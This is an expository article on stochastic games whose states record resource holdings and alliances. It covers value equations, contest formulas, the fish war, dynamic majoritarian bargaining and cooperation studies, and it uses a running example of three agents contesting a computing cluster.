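# Stochastic games whose states record resources and alliances

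## What a stochastic game is

A stochastic game is a mathematical model of several agents who act at the same time in each of a series of periods. An agent can be a person, a firm, a government, a program or anything else that chooses actions. Each period begins in a state, which describes the agents' situation. Their actions, together with chance, determine what each agent receives in that period and which state comes next. Game theorists have worked with the model since the 1950s. Machine learning researchers took it up in the 1990s and often call it a Markov game. In one family of these games, the state records who holds which resources and which agents have agreed to act together.

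Suppose three AI agents need the same computing cluster, which only one of them can control in a given week. Agent 1 controls it now and is allied with agent 2, so agent 2's jobs also run while agent 3's jobs wait. Agent 3 could try to seize the cluster alone, with poor odds, or first try to win over agent 2, which would give the pair better odds against agent 1. Next week, a different agent may control the cluster and the alliance may be different, which would change the sensible moves for every agent. Agent 1 might therefore give up some computing time now to keep agent 2 on its side, a choice that this week's payoffs alone can't explain.

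### The parts of the model

A stochastic game has six parts. *An Analysis of Stochastic Game Theory for Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Bowling and Veloso, 2000) lists the first five, and lecture slides from the University of Waterloo (2025) add the sixth, the discount factor.

- The agents, $N=\{1,\dots,n\}$. In the cluster case $n=3$.
- The states, $S$. A state of the cluster case has two entries, the holder and the current alliances. There are three possible holders and five ways to group three agents (all separate, one of three pairs, all together), which makes 15 states.
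- The action sets, $A_i$, one for each agent $i$. They can differ from state to state, since only the holder can share the cluster. A joint action $a=(a_1,\dots,a_n)$ has one action from every agent. With three actions each, three agents have 27 joint actions.
- The transition rule, $P(s'\mid s,a)$, which is the probability that the next state is $s'$ if the current state is $s$ and the agents choose $a$. For each pair of $s$ and $a$ these probabilities add up to 1. Even the small cluster case needs 15 × 27 = 405 such lists of probabilities.
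- The payoffs, $r_i(s,a)$: what agent $i$ receives in a period. Each agent has its own payoff function.
- The discount factor, $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1 by which a payoff shrinks for each period of delay.

When a payoff depends on a contest's outcome, such as who ends the week with the cluster, the modeller sets $r_i(s,a)$ to the expected payoff, using the probabilities in $P$. This loses no relevant information as long as the agents care only about expected totals.

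The total that agent $i$ tries to make large is the discounted sum

$$r_i(s_0,a_0)+\gamma\, r_i(s_1,a_1)+\gamma^2 r_i(s_2,a_2)+\cdots$$

where $s_t$ and $a_t$ are the state and joint action in period $t$. At $\gamma=0.9$ a payoff ten periods away counts for about 35 per cent of the same payoff today. A discount factor below 1 also keeps the sum finite, which is why Agents Lab's *Multiagent Learning I*, another set of lecture slides, excludes $\gamma=1$. A payoff of 1 in every period for ever adds up to $1/(1-\gamma)$, or 10 when $\gamma=0.9$.

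In 1994 Littman pointed out in *Markov games as a framework for multi-agent reinforcement learning* that $\gamma$ can stand for the probability that the game continues after the current move, rather than for impatience. If play survives each period with probability 0.9, it reaches period $t$ with probability $0.9^t$, which is the weight in the sum above. For the three agents, this could represent a 10 per cent chance each week that the owner sells the cluster and ends the game. One can also drop discounting and compare long-run average payoffs, as the Encyclopedia of Mathematics does in *Stochastic game* for games without an end. However, Littman notes that some undiscounted games have no optimal strategy, because it is always better to put off a risky action a little longer. For example, if agent 3 loses nothing by waiting, it can always delay its seizure attempt by another week.

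### One period, step by step

A period runs as follows.

1. All agents observe the current state $s$.
2. Each agent $i$ chooses an action $a_i$, without seeing what the others are choosing.
3. Each agent receives its payoff $r_i(s,a)$.
4. Chance draws the next state $s'$ with the probabilities $P(s'\mid s,a)$, and the next period starts there.

Suppose agent 1 shares the cluster, agent 2 supports agent 1, and agent 3 tries to seize the cluster. Agents 1 and 2 collect the payoffs from their jobs, the attempt lowers agent 3's payoff, and a random draw determines whether the attempt succeeds. If it does, agent 3 holds the cluster at the start of next week, and agents 1 and 2 must decide whether their alliance is still worth anything to them.

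The University of Waterloo slides rule out both observation and communication while the agents choose. This constrains models of alliances, because agents cannot make offers, accept them or threaten each other between steps. If such a message matters to the game, the modeller has to make it an action, and the reply often has to wait for the next period.

### Where chance enters

The transition rule covers both events that the agents can't control and contests whose odds depend on their actions. A power cut might close the cluster for a week whatever the agents do. An attempted seizure by agent 3 might succeed one time in ten while agent 2 supports agent 1, and one time in two once agent 2 has changed sides. Agents may also randomise over their own actions, but that randomness is part of their strategies.

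Write $\sigma_i(a_i\mid s)$ for the probability that agent $i$ chooses $a_i$ in state $s$. The chance of moving from $s$ to $s'$ is then

$$P_\sigma(s'\mid s)=\sum_{a}\Big(\prod_{i}\sigma_i(a_i\mid s)\Big)\,P(s'\mid s,a).$$

Someone who has only a log of who held the cluster each week could estimate the left-hand side, but could not tell how much of the uncertainty came from contests and how much from agents choosing at random. When an agent changes its behaviour, the probabilities $\sigma_i$ change but the rule $P$ does not, so a forecast that combines the two will fail when an alliance breaks.

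The product in the formula also rests on the assumption that the agents randomise independently. Two allies who want to strike in the same randomly chosen week therefore need a shared signal, which the modeller has to add, for instance as an extra entry in the state.

An agent may need to randomise when it chooses at the same moment as an opponent. In Littman's example of rock, paper, scissors, any fixed choice loses to an opponent who has worked it out, whereas playing each move with probability one third guarantees an average result of zero against anyone. An agent that can guard only one of two entrances to the cluster has much the same problem. In two-player zero-sum games where the players take turns, such as backgammon, some strategy without randomness always does at least as well as the best random one.

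### Strategies and the value of a state

A strategy is a rule for what an agent does in each situation, possibly at random. The most general strategies can use the whole history of play. For example, agent 1 could help agent 2 until agent 2 breaks a promise, then never help it again. A stationary strategy uses only the current state. It assigns one set of action probabilities $\sigma_i(\cdot\mid s)$ to every state $s$, the same in week 3 as in week 300. Stationary strategies are far fewer, and an agent can write one down as a finite table. With 15 states and three actions, there are still $3^{15}$, or about 14 million, stationary strategies that don't randomise.

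Agent 1's grudge is not stationary if the state lists only the present holder and alliances, but it becomes stationary if the state also records whether agent 2 has broken a promise. What the state records therefore determines which kinds of loyalty and punishment are possible in a stationary strategy.

The transition rule depends on a related condition, the Markov property: the current state and actions suffice to predict the next state, and the past adds nothing. In symbols,

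$$\Pr(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t,s_{t-1},a_{t-1},\dots,s_0,a_0)=P(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t).$$

This condition applies more to the description of the situation than to the world. If the cluster fails more often after three weeks under full load, the state has to include the recent load. If an alliance binds its members for a month, the state has to include how many weeks remain. In principle, one can always meet the condition by making the entire history the state, but then the state grows every period and never recurs, so nothing an agent learns in one state applies directly to another. A useful state includes only the parts of history that change the odds, the payoffs or the available actions.

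With everyone's strategies given, each state has a value for each agent: the expected discounted sum of its payoffs from that state on. Agents Lab writes it as a recursive equation for any number of agents, which in the notation used above is

$$V_i^{\sigma}(s)=\sum_{a}\Big(\prod_{j}\sigma_j(a_j\mid s)\Big)\Big[r_i(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,V_i^{\sigma}(s')\Big].$$

The square brackets contain the current payoff and the discounted value of the next state. The outer sum averages over the agents' possible actions. The value appears on both sides of the equation, so fixed stationary strategies give a system of linear equations, one per state, which has exactly one solution.

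A two-state version shows how this works. Suppose agent 1 earns 1 in a week when it holds the cluster and 0 otherwise. Suppose also that the strategies in use make it lose the cluster with probability 0.2 in a week when it has it, and regain it with probability 0.1 in a week when it does not. With $\gamma=0.9$,

$$V(\text{in})=1+0.9\,[\,0.8\,V(\text{in})+0.2\,V(\text{out})\,],$$
$$V(\text{out})=0+0.9\,[\,0.1\,V(\text{in})+0.9\,V(\text{out})\,].$$

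The solution is about 5.14 for holding the cluster and 2.43 for being without it. Permanent possession would be worth 10.

Now suppose agent 1 keeps its ally's share of computing time for one week and then returns to its old behaviour. It gains $g$ at once, but agent 2 stops helping, and the chance of losing the cluster that week rises from 0.2 to 0.6. The expected loss is $0.9\times0.4\times(5.14-2.43)$, or about 0.97, so cheating is worthwhile only if $g$ exceeds nearly a full week's earnings. If the state also recorded the broken alliance, the loss would probably be greater.

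In machine learning, the quantity in the square brackets is called the Q-value of a state and a joint action. The University of Waterloo slides describe agents at each stage as playing an ordinary one-shot game whose payoffs are these Q-values. This view of a stochastic game is helpful, though the payoffs in each one-shot game depend on what everyone will do in all the later ones.

### Best response and Nash equilibrium

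An agent can't pick a good strategy without considering the other agents' strategies. Bowling and Veloso illustrate this with matching pennies, where two players each show a coin and the first wins a dollar if the sides match and loses a dollar if they differ. The first player should show heads against an opponent who shows heads and tails against one who shows tails, so no strategy is best against every opponent. One can define only a best response, which is a strategy that does as well as possible against particular strategies of the other players.

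If agents 2 and 3 use stationary strategies, finding agent 1's best response is a one-agent problem in which the other two are part of the environment and act with known probabilities. Such a problem always has an optimal strategy that is stationary and involves no randomness, so agent 1 can respond optimally without randomising. It randomises to prevent the others from exploiting it.

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per agent, in which each is a best response to the rest. With $\sigma_{-i}$ for the strategies of everyone except $i$, the condition is

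$$V_i^{(\sigma_i,\sigma_{-i})}(s)\;\ge\;V_i^{(\sigma_i',\sigma_{-i})}(s)\quad\text{for every agent } i \text{ and every alternative } \sigma_i',$$

where $s$ is the state in which the game starts. If the strategies are stationary and the condition holds for every possible $s$, they form a Markov perfect equilibrium. Either way the test covers agents who depart alone. Agents 2 and 3 might both gain by changing course together, and the strategies would still pass, which is awkward in a game about alliances.

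The payoffs determine how far the agents' interests conflict. In a two-agent zero-sum game, $r_1(s,a)=-r_2(s,a)$ everywhere, so whatever one agent gains the other loses. In a general-sum game, the payoffs can add up to anything, so both agents may be better off if they cooperate. Bowling and Veloso classify games in which all agents have the same payoff function as general-sum. A zero-sum game has a unique value, but several strategies may achieve it. For example, if every payoff is zero, any strategies form an equilibrium. Bowling and Veloso's description of the equilibrium of a zero-sum game as unique is therefore slightly too strong.

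In 1994, Littman considered only two agents with opposed interests, and acknowledged that this simplified the mathematics but ruled out cooperation. Whether agents can benefit from an alliance depends on the number of agents as much as on the sum of their payoffs. If the cluster has a fixed number of hours and each agent's payoff is its share, the three payoffs always have the same total, but agents 1 and 2 can still gain together at agent 3's expense. Two agents with a fixed total can't do this because there is no third agent to take hours from.

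### One agent, one state, one period

Three simpler models are special cases of stochastic games. Bowling and Veloso treat stochastic games as combining two of them: the Markov decision process, which has one agent and multiple states, and the matrix game, which has multiple agents and one state.

With a single agent, the game is a Markov decision process, the standard model behind reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards by trial and error. Agent 1 can still win the cluster and lose it again, and the state can even record its alliance with agent 2. But agent 2 has no payoffs and makes no choices. It keeps or breaks the alliance with probabilities that the modeller set, and these stay the same even when agent 1 adopts a strategy that would give a real partner strong reason to respond. The model is therefore a poor description of a world in which the other agents also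 learn and adapt.

If there are several agents and only one state, they play a repeated game, with the same actions and payoffs every period. The cluster cannot change hands in a way that affects later periods, since a new holder with new options would be a new state. Alliances can last only through strategies that depend on past play, such as "help agent 2 for as long as it helps me". Stationary strategies cannot express this, because with one state a stationary strategy uses the same mix of actions every period. An alliance also cannot give its members new powers, such as pooled capacity, that last into the following week.

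A stochastic game with only one period is a matrix game, a table with one cell for each joint action and a payoff for every agent in each cell. The modeller can add a bonus for whoever ends up with the cluster, but the bonus is a fixed number, whereas in a game with more periods the value of holding the cluster depends on how the other agents respond later. Promises have no force in a single period because no agent can later reward keeping them or punish breaking them. The general model also covers games that end after a fixed number of periods. The modeller includes the date in the state and, after the last period, moves play to an absorbing state, which it can never leave and where all payoffs are zero.

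### Origin of the model

Lloyd Shapley introduced the model in *Stochastic Games* (1953), which treated two agents in a zero-sum game with finitely many states and actions. He assumed that play eventually ends with probability 1, a condition that *On Nonterminating Stochastic Games* later dropped. Solan and Vieille (2015), in *Stochastic games*, call Shapley's model the first general dynamic model of a game. Shapley proved that the games he studied have an equilibrium in stationary strategies, and Fink extended the result to many agents and general-sum payoffs, as *On the complexity of computing Markov perfect equilibrium in general-sum stochastic games* recounts.

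Machine learning researchers came to stochastic games through reinforcement learning, which in the early 1990s was based on Markov decision processes and so had to treat any second agent as part of the environment. In *A Retrospective for "Markov games that people play"*, Littman recalls that he wanted a program to learn a video game called sumo, designed by his mentor David Ackley. He saw that a good player would need to act somewhat randomly to fool its opponent, but the learning method he had in mind could not produce random behaviour. That led him to game theory and to his 1994 paper.

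At the time, Littman thought of Markov games as a generalisation of Markov decision processes. He later learned that Shapley's model came first, in 1953, and that Markov decision processes, which date from 1957, are its one-agent special case. He now wishes he had used the older name, stochastic games, and had said more about general-sum games, which he put off in the hope of having something to report by the next deadline. They proved much subtler than he expected, and after several more papers on them he is still unsure that they can be meaningfully solved.

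## How a state records who holds resources

In the cluster case, one entry of the state records which agent holds the cluster, which is enough because there is only one resource and it can't be divided. In games with more resources, the state must record amounts, usually as a holdings vector $h=(h_1,\dots,h_n)$, where $h_i$ is agent $i$'s amount. If agent 1 controls the cluster, $h=(1,0,0)$. If the three agents own 6, 3 and 1 servers, $h=(6,3,1)$. With several kinds of resource, such as servers and money, the vector becomes a table with a row for each agent and a column for each kind, and the number of possible states grows fast.

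Some resources have no owner until an agent takes them, such as fish in the sea or a pool of computing credits that any agent can draw on. The state can record a common stock like this as one number, $x$, and needs a holdings vector as well only if the agents keep what they take. An agent has a reason to take more from a common stock than it would use from its own holdings, because it shares the loss with everyone else instead of bearing all of it.

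The kind of resource also affects what the state has to track. The survey *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Resources Allocation Optimization* (Hady, Hu and colleagues, 2025) represents indivisible resources such as machines as whole numbers and divisible ones such as bandwidth as real numbers. It limits the use of a renewable resource in each period, $x_i(t)\le R_i(t)$, and the total use of a non-renewable one over time, $\sum_t x_i(t)\le R_i$. With a limit on total use, the amount an agent can still use depends on all its past use, so the state has to include the remaining amount. If an agent has used 70 hours of a 100-hour budget, the state records $h_i=30$ and doesn't need to record when the agent used the 70 hours.

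Some of the survey's renewable resources, such as solar energy and processor time, come back whatever the agents do. Fish are also renewable, but they grow back only from the fish that are left, so the state still has to record how many are left.

### What holdings change

Holdings can affect three parts of the model. They limit the actions in $A_i$, since an agent with three servers can't lend four. They change the payoffs $r_i$, since more servers run more jobs. And they shift the probabilities in $P$, since a better-equipped agent is more likely to win a fight over the cluster.

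A resource can be valuable even if it has only one of these effects. Suppose agent 2 owns a server that runs no jobs but improves the agent's odds of keeping its other servers. The server adds nothing to this week's payoff, but it raises $V_2(s)$ because it makes good states more likely next week. Measuring a unit's worth to an agent therefore requires comparing the values of two states, one with the unit and one without it.

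### Seizure

When agents can take resources from each other, whether by force, in court or by outspending a rival, the modeller needs a rule that turns resources into odds. Economists often use this contest formula:

$$p_i=\frac{x_i^m}{\sum_j x_j^m}.$$

Here $p_i$ is agent $i$'s probability of winning, $x_i$ is the amount it commits, and the sum covers all agents in the contest. The exponent $m$ sets how much a lead in resources matters. An agent that commits 6 units against 3 wins with probability $6/9=2/3$ at $m=1$ and $36/45=0.8$ at $m=2$. At $m=0$ each side wins with probability $1/2$, and at very large $m$ the side with more units almost always wins.

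If the agents commit everything they have, then $x_i=h_i$ and the formula supplies the transition rule directly. Say the winner takes one unit from the loser. From the state $(6,3)$ with $m=1$, play moves to $(7,2)$ with probability 2/3 and to $(5,4)$ with probability 1/3. Agent 1's odds in the next contest are 7/9 after a win and 5/9 after a loss, so an early lead tends to grow. If the two agents fight over a unit in every period until one of them owns all $N$ units, then at $m=1$ an agent that starts with $x$ units ends up with everything with probability

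$$\frac{1}{2^{N-1}}\sum_{k=0}^{x-1}\binom{N-1}{k}.$$

For $N=9$ and $x=6$, the chance is 219/256, or about 86 per cent. At $m=2$ it is about 93 per cent. A two-to-one lead is therefore worth much more than the odds of a single contest suggest.

The agents may also choose how much to commit. Then $x_i$ is an action with upper limit $h_i$, and holdings affect both the available actions and the odds. The modeller separately decides whether agents lose what they commit. This matters a lot because, if they do, winning one contest can leave an agent too weak for the next.

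The formula assumes that only ratios matter, so 600 units against 300 give the same odds as 6 against 3. It gives the defender no advantage unless the modeller adds one. An agent with no resources can never win any back.

### Extraction and regrowth

The total amount of a resource stays the same when agents contest existing units, but it can change when they consume a resource that regrows. *The Great Fish War* (Levhari and Mirman, 1980), prompted by international conflicts over fishing rights, models two agents who fish from the same stock. Levhari and Mirman describe an equilibrium in which each agent reacts to the current stock and not to the other's past actions. In this report's terms, the strategies are stationary and the state is one number, the size of the stock.

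Let $x$ be the stock. Agent $i$ catches $c_i$ and receives the payoff $\log c_i$, so each extra fish is worth less than the one before. The next stock is $(x-c_1-c_2)^\alpha$, with $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. In these units, an unfished stock settles at 1. With $\alpha=0.9$, an unfished stock of 0.5 grows to about 0.54 in one step.

Suppose agent 2 always takes the same share of the stock. To find agent 1's best response, guess that its value has the form $V(x)=A\log x+B$ and put this into the recursive equation for the value of a state:

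$$A\log x+B=\max_{c_1}\big[\log c_1+\gamma\,(\alpha A\log(x-c_1-c_2)+B)\big].$$

If both catches are proportional to $x$, each logarithm on the right contributes one $\log x$. Matching the two sides gives $A=1+\alpha\gamma A$, so $A=1/(1-\alpha\gamma)$. At the best $c_1$ the derivative of the bracket is zero:

$$\frac{1}{c_1}=\frac{\alpha\gamma A}{x-c_1-c_2},\qquad\text{which rearranges to}\qquad c_1=(1-\alpha\gamma)(x-c_2).$$

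Agent 1 thus takes the share $1-\alpha\gamma$ of whatever agent 2 leaves, and agent 2 does the same in return. Solving the two conditions together, each catches $\frac{1-\alpha\gamma}{2-\alpha\gamma}$ of the stock, and they leave

$$\frac{\alpha\gamma}{2-\alpha\gamma}.$$

If the agents act jointly to maximise the sum of their payoffs, the same algebra applies to their total catch, but with no rival's catch to subtract. Together they take a fraction $1-\alpha\gamma$ of the stock and leave $\alpha\gamma$.

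With $\alpha=\gamma=0.9$, two agents leave 81 per cent of the stock each period if they act jointly and 68 per cent if they act separately, and the difference compounds over time. If the agents leave a share $q$ every period, the stock settles where $x=(qx)^\alpha$, or $x=q^{\alpha/(1-\alpha)}$, which here is $q^9$. The long-run stock is about 0.150 under joint action and 0.031 under separate action. Agents who fish separately each take a larger share of a much smaller stock, and in the long run each catches about a third as much as under joint action. Over the whole game, starting from the same stock, acting jointly is worth as much to each agent as acting separately with a 25 per cent larger catch in every period.

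Neither agent can achieve the joint catch by limiting only its own fishing. If agent 2 limited itself to its half of the joint catch, 9.5 per cent of the stock, agent 1's best response would be to take 19 per cent of the remainder, or about 17 per cent of the whole stock. That is more than the 16 per cent it takes when both fish freely.

*Fish Wars* extends the game to any number of countries and to different coalition structures. An alliance whose members maximise the sum of their payoffs behaves like a single agent, so the share left in the sea depends on the number of separate groups. The last two rows show the effects of an alliance between two of three agents, with the same $\alpha$ and $\gamma$.

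| Who fishes | Share each agent takes | Share left | Long-run stock | Long-run catch per agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two agents, jointly | 9.5% | 81% | 0.150 | 0.0143 |
| Two agents, separately | 16.0% | 68% | 0.031 | 0.0050 |
| Three agents, separately | 13.8% | 59% | 0.008 | 0.0011 |
| Two allies and an outsider | 8.0% per ally, 16.0% for the outsider | 68% | 0.031 | 0.0025 per ally, 0.0050 for the outsider |

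The two allies gain the equivalent of a 9 per cent larger catch per period from their agreement. The outsider gains the equivalent of more than doubling its catch, so each agent would rather be outside someone else's alliance than inside one.

The logarithm and the power function make the game solvable by hand, but they also exclude some outcomes. A catch of zero has a payoff of minus infinity, so no agent will risk emptying the sea, and the stock can become very small but can't disappear. The restriction to stationary strategies also affects the results. Cave (1987), in *Long-Term Competition in a Dynamic Game*, let catches in the same game depend on past behaviour as well as on the stock, and worked out when the resulting equilibria are efficient, meaning that no agent could do better without another doing worse.

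### Redistribution by vote

Agents can also reallocate resources by agreement. Kalandrakis (2004), in *A three-player dynamic majoritarian bargaining game*, analysed three legislators who divide a new dollar in every period. A period has three steps:

1. Chance picks one legislator to make a proposal, each with probability 1/3.
2. The proposer suggests a division of the dollar.
3. All three vote. If at least two accept, the division takes effect. Otherwise they divide the dollar as they did in the last period.

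The state is the last division of the dollar, $s=(s_1,s_2,s_3)$, and each legislator's payoff is its share of the current dollar. The last division stays in place if a proposal fails, so a proposer has to offer more to win the vote of a legislator who received a large share last time. Legislators see the proposal before they vote, so a strict version of the model from the previous section would split each period in two and include the pending proposal in the state.

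An earlier working paper, Kalandrakis's *On The Centrality of Policy Outcomes in Dynamic Majoritarian Bargaining Games* (2001), finds a Markov perfect equilibrium by working backwards from the most unequal divisions. Suppose one legislator had the whole dollar in the last period. Whoever proposes next can take all of it. If the proposer had nothing before, the other legislator with nothing has no reason to object, and two of the three votes are enough. The next period then starts from the same kind of division, so a randomly chosen proposer takes the whole dollar every time.

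Suppose the last division was $(s_1,s_2,0)$, with $s_1$ larger than $s_2$. With probability 2/3, legislator 1 or 2 proposes and takes the whole dollar with the vote of legislator 3, who gets nothing today either way and benefits from cheap partners later. If legislator 3 proposes, it has to buy a vote. When the gap between the two shares is large, it pays $s_2$ to legislator 2 and keeps the rest.

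When the two shares are close, the partner with the larger share may accept less. Suppose the discount factor is $\gamma=0.9$ and the current division is $(0.55,\,0.45,\,0)$. If everyone expected legislator 3 to choose legislator 2, then legislator 1 would expect to be left out whenever legislator 3 proposed. By Kalandrakis's formula, legislator 1 would then accept about 0.35, less than the 0.45 that legislator 2 requires, so legislator 3 would prefer legislator 1 as a partner. In equilibrium, legislator 3 chooses between them at random, with probabilities that make both require the same share. At this discount factor, it does so whenever $s_2$ is above about 0.40. The share a legislator requires for its vote therefore depends on current holdings and on who expects to be in the next majority.

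Divisions in which all three legislators have something can occur only at the start, because no proposer gives a share to more than one other legislator. From any starting point, the expected time until one legislator takes everything is at most 2.5 periods. In the 2004 article, the long-run result is the same for every initial division and every discount factor, so patience does not change it, even though patient legislators can foresee it.

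Each legislator's expected payoff is $1/(3(1-\gamma))$, or 3.33 at $\gamma=0.9$, the same as under a permanent equal split. Risk-averse legislators would all prefer the equal split, but legislators in this game care only about their expected share. Kalandrakis says that the equilibrium is not unique and that the others he could find have the same payoffs, but whether all of them do remains an open question. He also suggests that these dynamics help explain why legislatures often negotiate budgets with a fixed fallback, such as zero spending, instead of last year's allocation. For agents that share a computing cluster, the fallback rule could matter as much as the voting rule.

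### Cooperation when defection degrades the resource

In the fish war, the agents overuse the stock even though they know it will shrink. A shrinking resource can also encourage restraint, if agents can respond to what the others did. *Evolution of cooperation in stochastic games* (Hilbe, Šimsa and colleagues, 2018) studies this using two states, with a prisoner's dilemma in each. In a prisoner's dilemma, both agents are better off if both cooperate, but each gains by defecting. Cooperation costs the agent $c=1$ and gives its partner a benefit of $b_1=2$ in the rich state or $b_2=1.2$ in the poor one. The agents are in the rich state only if both cooperated in the previous round.

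Hilbe and colleagues ran computer simulations of a population of 100 agents that learn by imitation. Each agent had a simple strategy that depended on the current state and both players' last actions, and it made an error in one move out of a thousand. After every agent had played every other, one agent compared its payoff with that of a randomly chosen agent and tended to copy that agent's strategy if it had earned more. Occasionally, an agent switched to a random strategy instead. The published trajectories average 100 such simulations.

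Populations in the two-state game moved quickly towards full cooperation. When the agents played only the rich game or only the poor game, cooperation stayed low. The same pattern appeared in groups of four who contributed to a common fund, which multiplied contributions by 1.6 in the rich state and 1.2 in the poor state.

The strategy behind this result in the two-agent game is win-stay, lose-shift, under which an agent cooperates if both agents did the same thing in the last round and defects otherwise. Its stability follows from counting what one defection costs. Two agents who both use it earn $b_1-c$ each per round. An agent that defects once saves $c$. In the next round both defect, so it loses $b_1-c$. Then both cooperate again, but in the poor state, which costs it a further $b_1-b_2$. After that they are back in the rich state. Defection doesn't pay if

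$$c\le (b_1-c)+(b_1-b_2),\qquad\text{that is,}\qquad 2b_1-b_2\ge 2c.$$

With the numbers above, a defector gains 1 and loses 1.8. If the rich game were the only one, the resource could not degrade, so the last term would disappear and the defector would gain 1 and lose 1. The rich game alone is therefore exactly on the borderline, and the comparison in the simulation depends partly on that choice of benefit. Hilbe and colleagues report that the two-state game's advantage is greatest for intermediate values of $b_1$. If $b_1$ is too low, even the double loss does not deter defection, and if it is high, agents cooperate in the rich game anyway.

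Whether agents cooperate depends more on which actions lead to richer or poorer states than on how rich the agents are. Hilbe and colleagues tried all eight games in which the agents' last actions alone determine the next state with certainty. The agents spent more time in the rich state in six of these games, but they cooperated in only two. In both, mutual cooperation led to the rich state and mutual defection to the poor one. Which state followed when only one agent defected made no difference.

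How quickly defection damages the shared fund also affects cooperation. In a game with four agents and five states, the next state depended on how many agents had cooperated. The cooperation rate was 0.90 when any defection immediately reduced the fund's multiplier to its lowest level, 0.77 when the damage grew gradually with the number of defectors, and 0.68 when the damage was delayed. It was only 0.15 when the fund kept its highest multiplier whatever the agents did. In another variant, mutual cooperation restored the rich state only with some probability. Average payoffs were highest when that probability was moderate, because the agents needed a real chance of recovery but were only weakly deterred by a loss they could easily reverse.

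These agents could all see which state they were in. *The effect of environmental information on evolution of cooperation in stochastic games* (Kleshnina, Hilbe and colleagues, 2023) compared them with agents who could not, using $b_1=1.8$, $b_2=1.3$ and $c=1$. In one game, any defection led to the poor state, which ended after one round whatever the agents did. Agents who knew the state learned to cooperate, while agents who didn't mostly defected. Informed agents could follow a defection with two rounds of mutual defection and resume cooperation only in the poor state, which made the punishment longer. Uninformed agents had to rely on ordinary win-stay, lose-shift, which works in this game only if $b_1 > 2c$.

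The result reversed after a small change to the game, which let the agents leave the poor state only if at least one of them cooperated. Uninformed populations then cooperated more than informed ones. Win-stay, lose-shift was now stable without information. Informed agents had 256 possible strategies instead of 16, and their populations could drift from win-stay, lose-shift to similar strategies that did just as well for a while but let defectors in. Kleshnina and colleagues found that information usually helps cooperation, with exceptions like this one. A modeller who assumes that everyone can see all holdings should still check whether the conclusion depends on that assumption.

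In *Governing Strategic Dynamics*, Shi, Xie and Li (2025) tested a learning method on a resource game with three states. The table gives the game's payoffs and transitions.

| State | Both cooperate | Cooperate alone | Defect alone | Both defect | How the state changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rich | 4 | 0 | 5 | 1 | To poor if both defect |
| Poor | 2 | 0 | 3 | 0.5 | To rich with probability 0.8 if both cooperate, to collapsed if both defect |
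| Collapsed | 0.5 | −0.5 | 1 | 0 | To poor with probability 0.2 if both cooperate |

In this game, each agent has a stationary strategy made up of its probabilities of cooperating in the rich, poor and collapsed states. Its score is its average payoff, weighted by how often the strategies lead to each state in the long run. The learning method tests each new strategy against current opponents and a slowly changing reference opponent, which makes progress easier to measure while everyone else is learning. Over 30 runs, the final cooperation rates averaged about 0.95 in the rich state, 0.98 in the poor state and 0.92 in the collapsed state. Agents using several other learning methods cooperated much less in the rich state.

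The cooperation in the rich state is not an equilibrium of the game Shi and colleagues describe, though they interpret it as a convention that holds up when opponents change. The rich state deteriorates only if both agents defect, so an agent whose partner nearly always cooperates can defect there at little risk. By the payoffs and probabilities above, an agent that switched to defecting in the rich state and changed nothing else would raise its average payoff from about 3.8 to about 4.6. This gain may explain why some of the learning methods produced less cooperation in the rich state.

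Two changes to the game would make defection less attractive. The first is to make a single defection enough to degrade the rich state. An agent that always defected there against a full cooperator would earn 5 for one round and then 2 per round for an average of 1.25 rounds. That is about 3.3 per round, less than the 4 it could earn by cooperating. The second is to let the agents respond to past actions, as they could in the simulations by Hilbe and colleagues. Stationary strategies can't do this in the three-state game because the state records only the condition of the resource.

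## How a state records alliances

In the cluster case, the state also lists the current alliances. There are five possible lists if each agent belongs to exactly one group. A modeller who drops this assumption has to record alliances differently. How the state records alliances affects which ones can exist, who can end them and what happens to the other members when someone ends one.

### Coalition structures, networks and agreements

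A coalition structure divides the agents into separate groups, such as $\{1,2\},\{3\}$. This suits alliances that exclude each other, such as teams that pool all their servers. It can't represent agent 2 being allied with both agents 1 and 3 while those two remain rivals, and it doesn't record what the allies have agreed to do.

In most models a group forms only if all its members consent, but a single member can leave. The modeller then has to decide what happens to the rest. Konishi and Ray (2003), in *Coalition formation as a dynamic process*, consider a group of three agents that one agent leaves. Their framework allows the other two either to stay together or to separate.

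The answer can determine whether leaving pays. Suppose three agents fish jointly in the fish war from the previous section, with $\alpha=\gamma=0.9$, and the coalition structure never changes again after one of them leaves. If an agent takes a share $\theta$ of the stock each period and the agents together leave a share $q$, solving the value equation gives

$$(1-\gamma)V=\log\theta+\frac{\alpha\gamma}{1-\alpha\gamma}\log q+\text{a term that depends only on the initial stock.}$$

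The first two terms add up to −3.66 when all three fish jointly. An agent that leaves gets −3.47 if the other two stay together and −4.25 if they split up. Leaving is therefore as good as a 20 per cent larger catch in every period if the others stay together, and as bad as losing 45 per cent of the catch if they split up.

A network records whether each pair of agents has a tie, so agent 2 can now have ties to two rivals. Usually both agents must consent to a new tie, and either can cut an existing one. When an agent leaves, the ties among the others stay as they were, but any two agents connected only through it are no longer connected. A network can't distinguish one three-way agreement from three separate two-way deals, because both appear as a triangle. The difference matters if one agent's exit would void the three-way agreement.

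In a stochastic game of network formation, the state includes the current network, and each agent's action is a list of the partners it wants. A tie exists in the next period if two agents list each other. With three agents, there are 8 networks and 64 joint actions. The modeller can add chance by specifying a probability that a tie forms when both agents want it. Listing a partner has no effect unless the partner does the same, so it is always an equilibrium for nobody to list anyone, no matter how valuable the ties would be.

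A list of agreements can also record who signed each one, what each signatory owes, how long the agreement lasts and how it can end. The list can grow without limit, so the modeller has to restrict it to keep the number of states finite. *Does the grand coalition form?* (Heitzig, 2026) allows two agreements to exist together only if they have no members in common or one contains all the members of the other. For example, agents 1 and 2 can have their own agreement inside one that covers agents 1, 2 and 3.

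One of Heitzig's examples shows that this nesting affects payoffs. Three identical agents contribute to a public good, and without agreements each receives 2.5 per period. If agents 1 and 2 sign an agreement, they receive 3 each, while agent 3 benefits from their larger contributions and receives 4.5. An agreement among all three raises the total to 13.5, and the signatories split the increase equally. If they sign it at the start, each receives 4.5. If they sign it on top of the pair's agreement, agents 1 and 2 receive 4 each and agent 3 receives 5.5. A coalition structure would show one group of three in both cases, so it would not record whether the pair had signed first.

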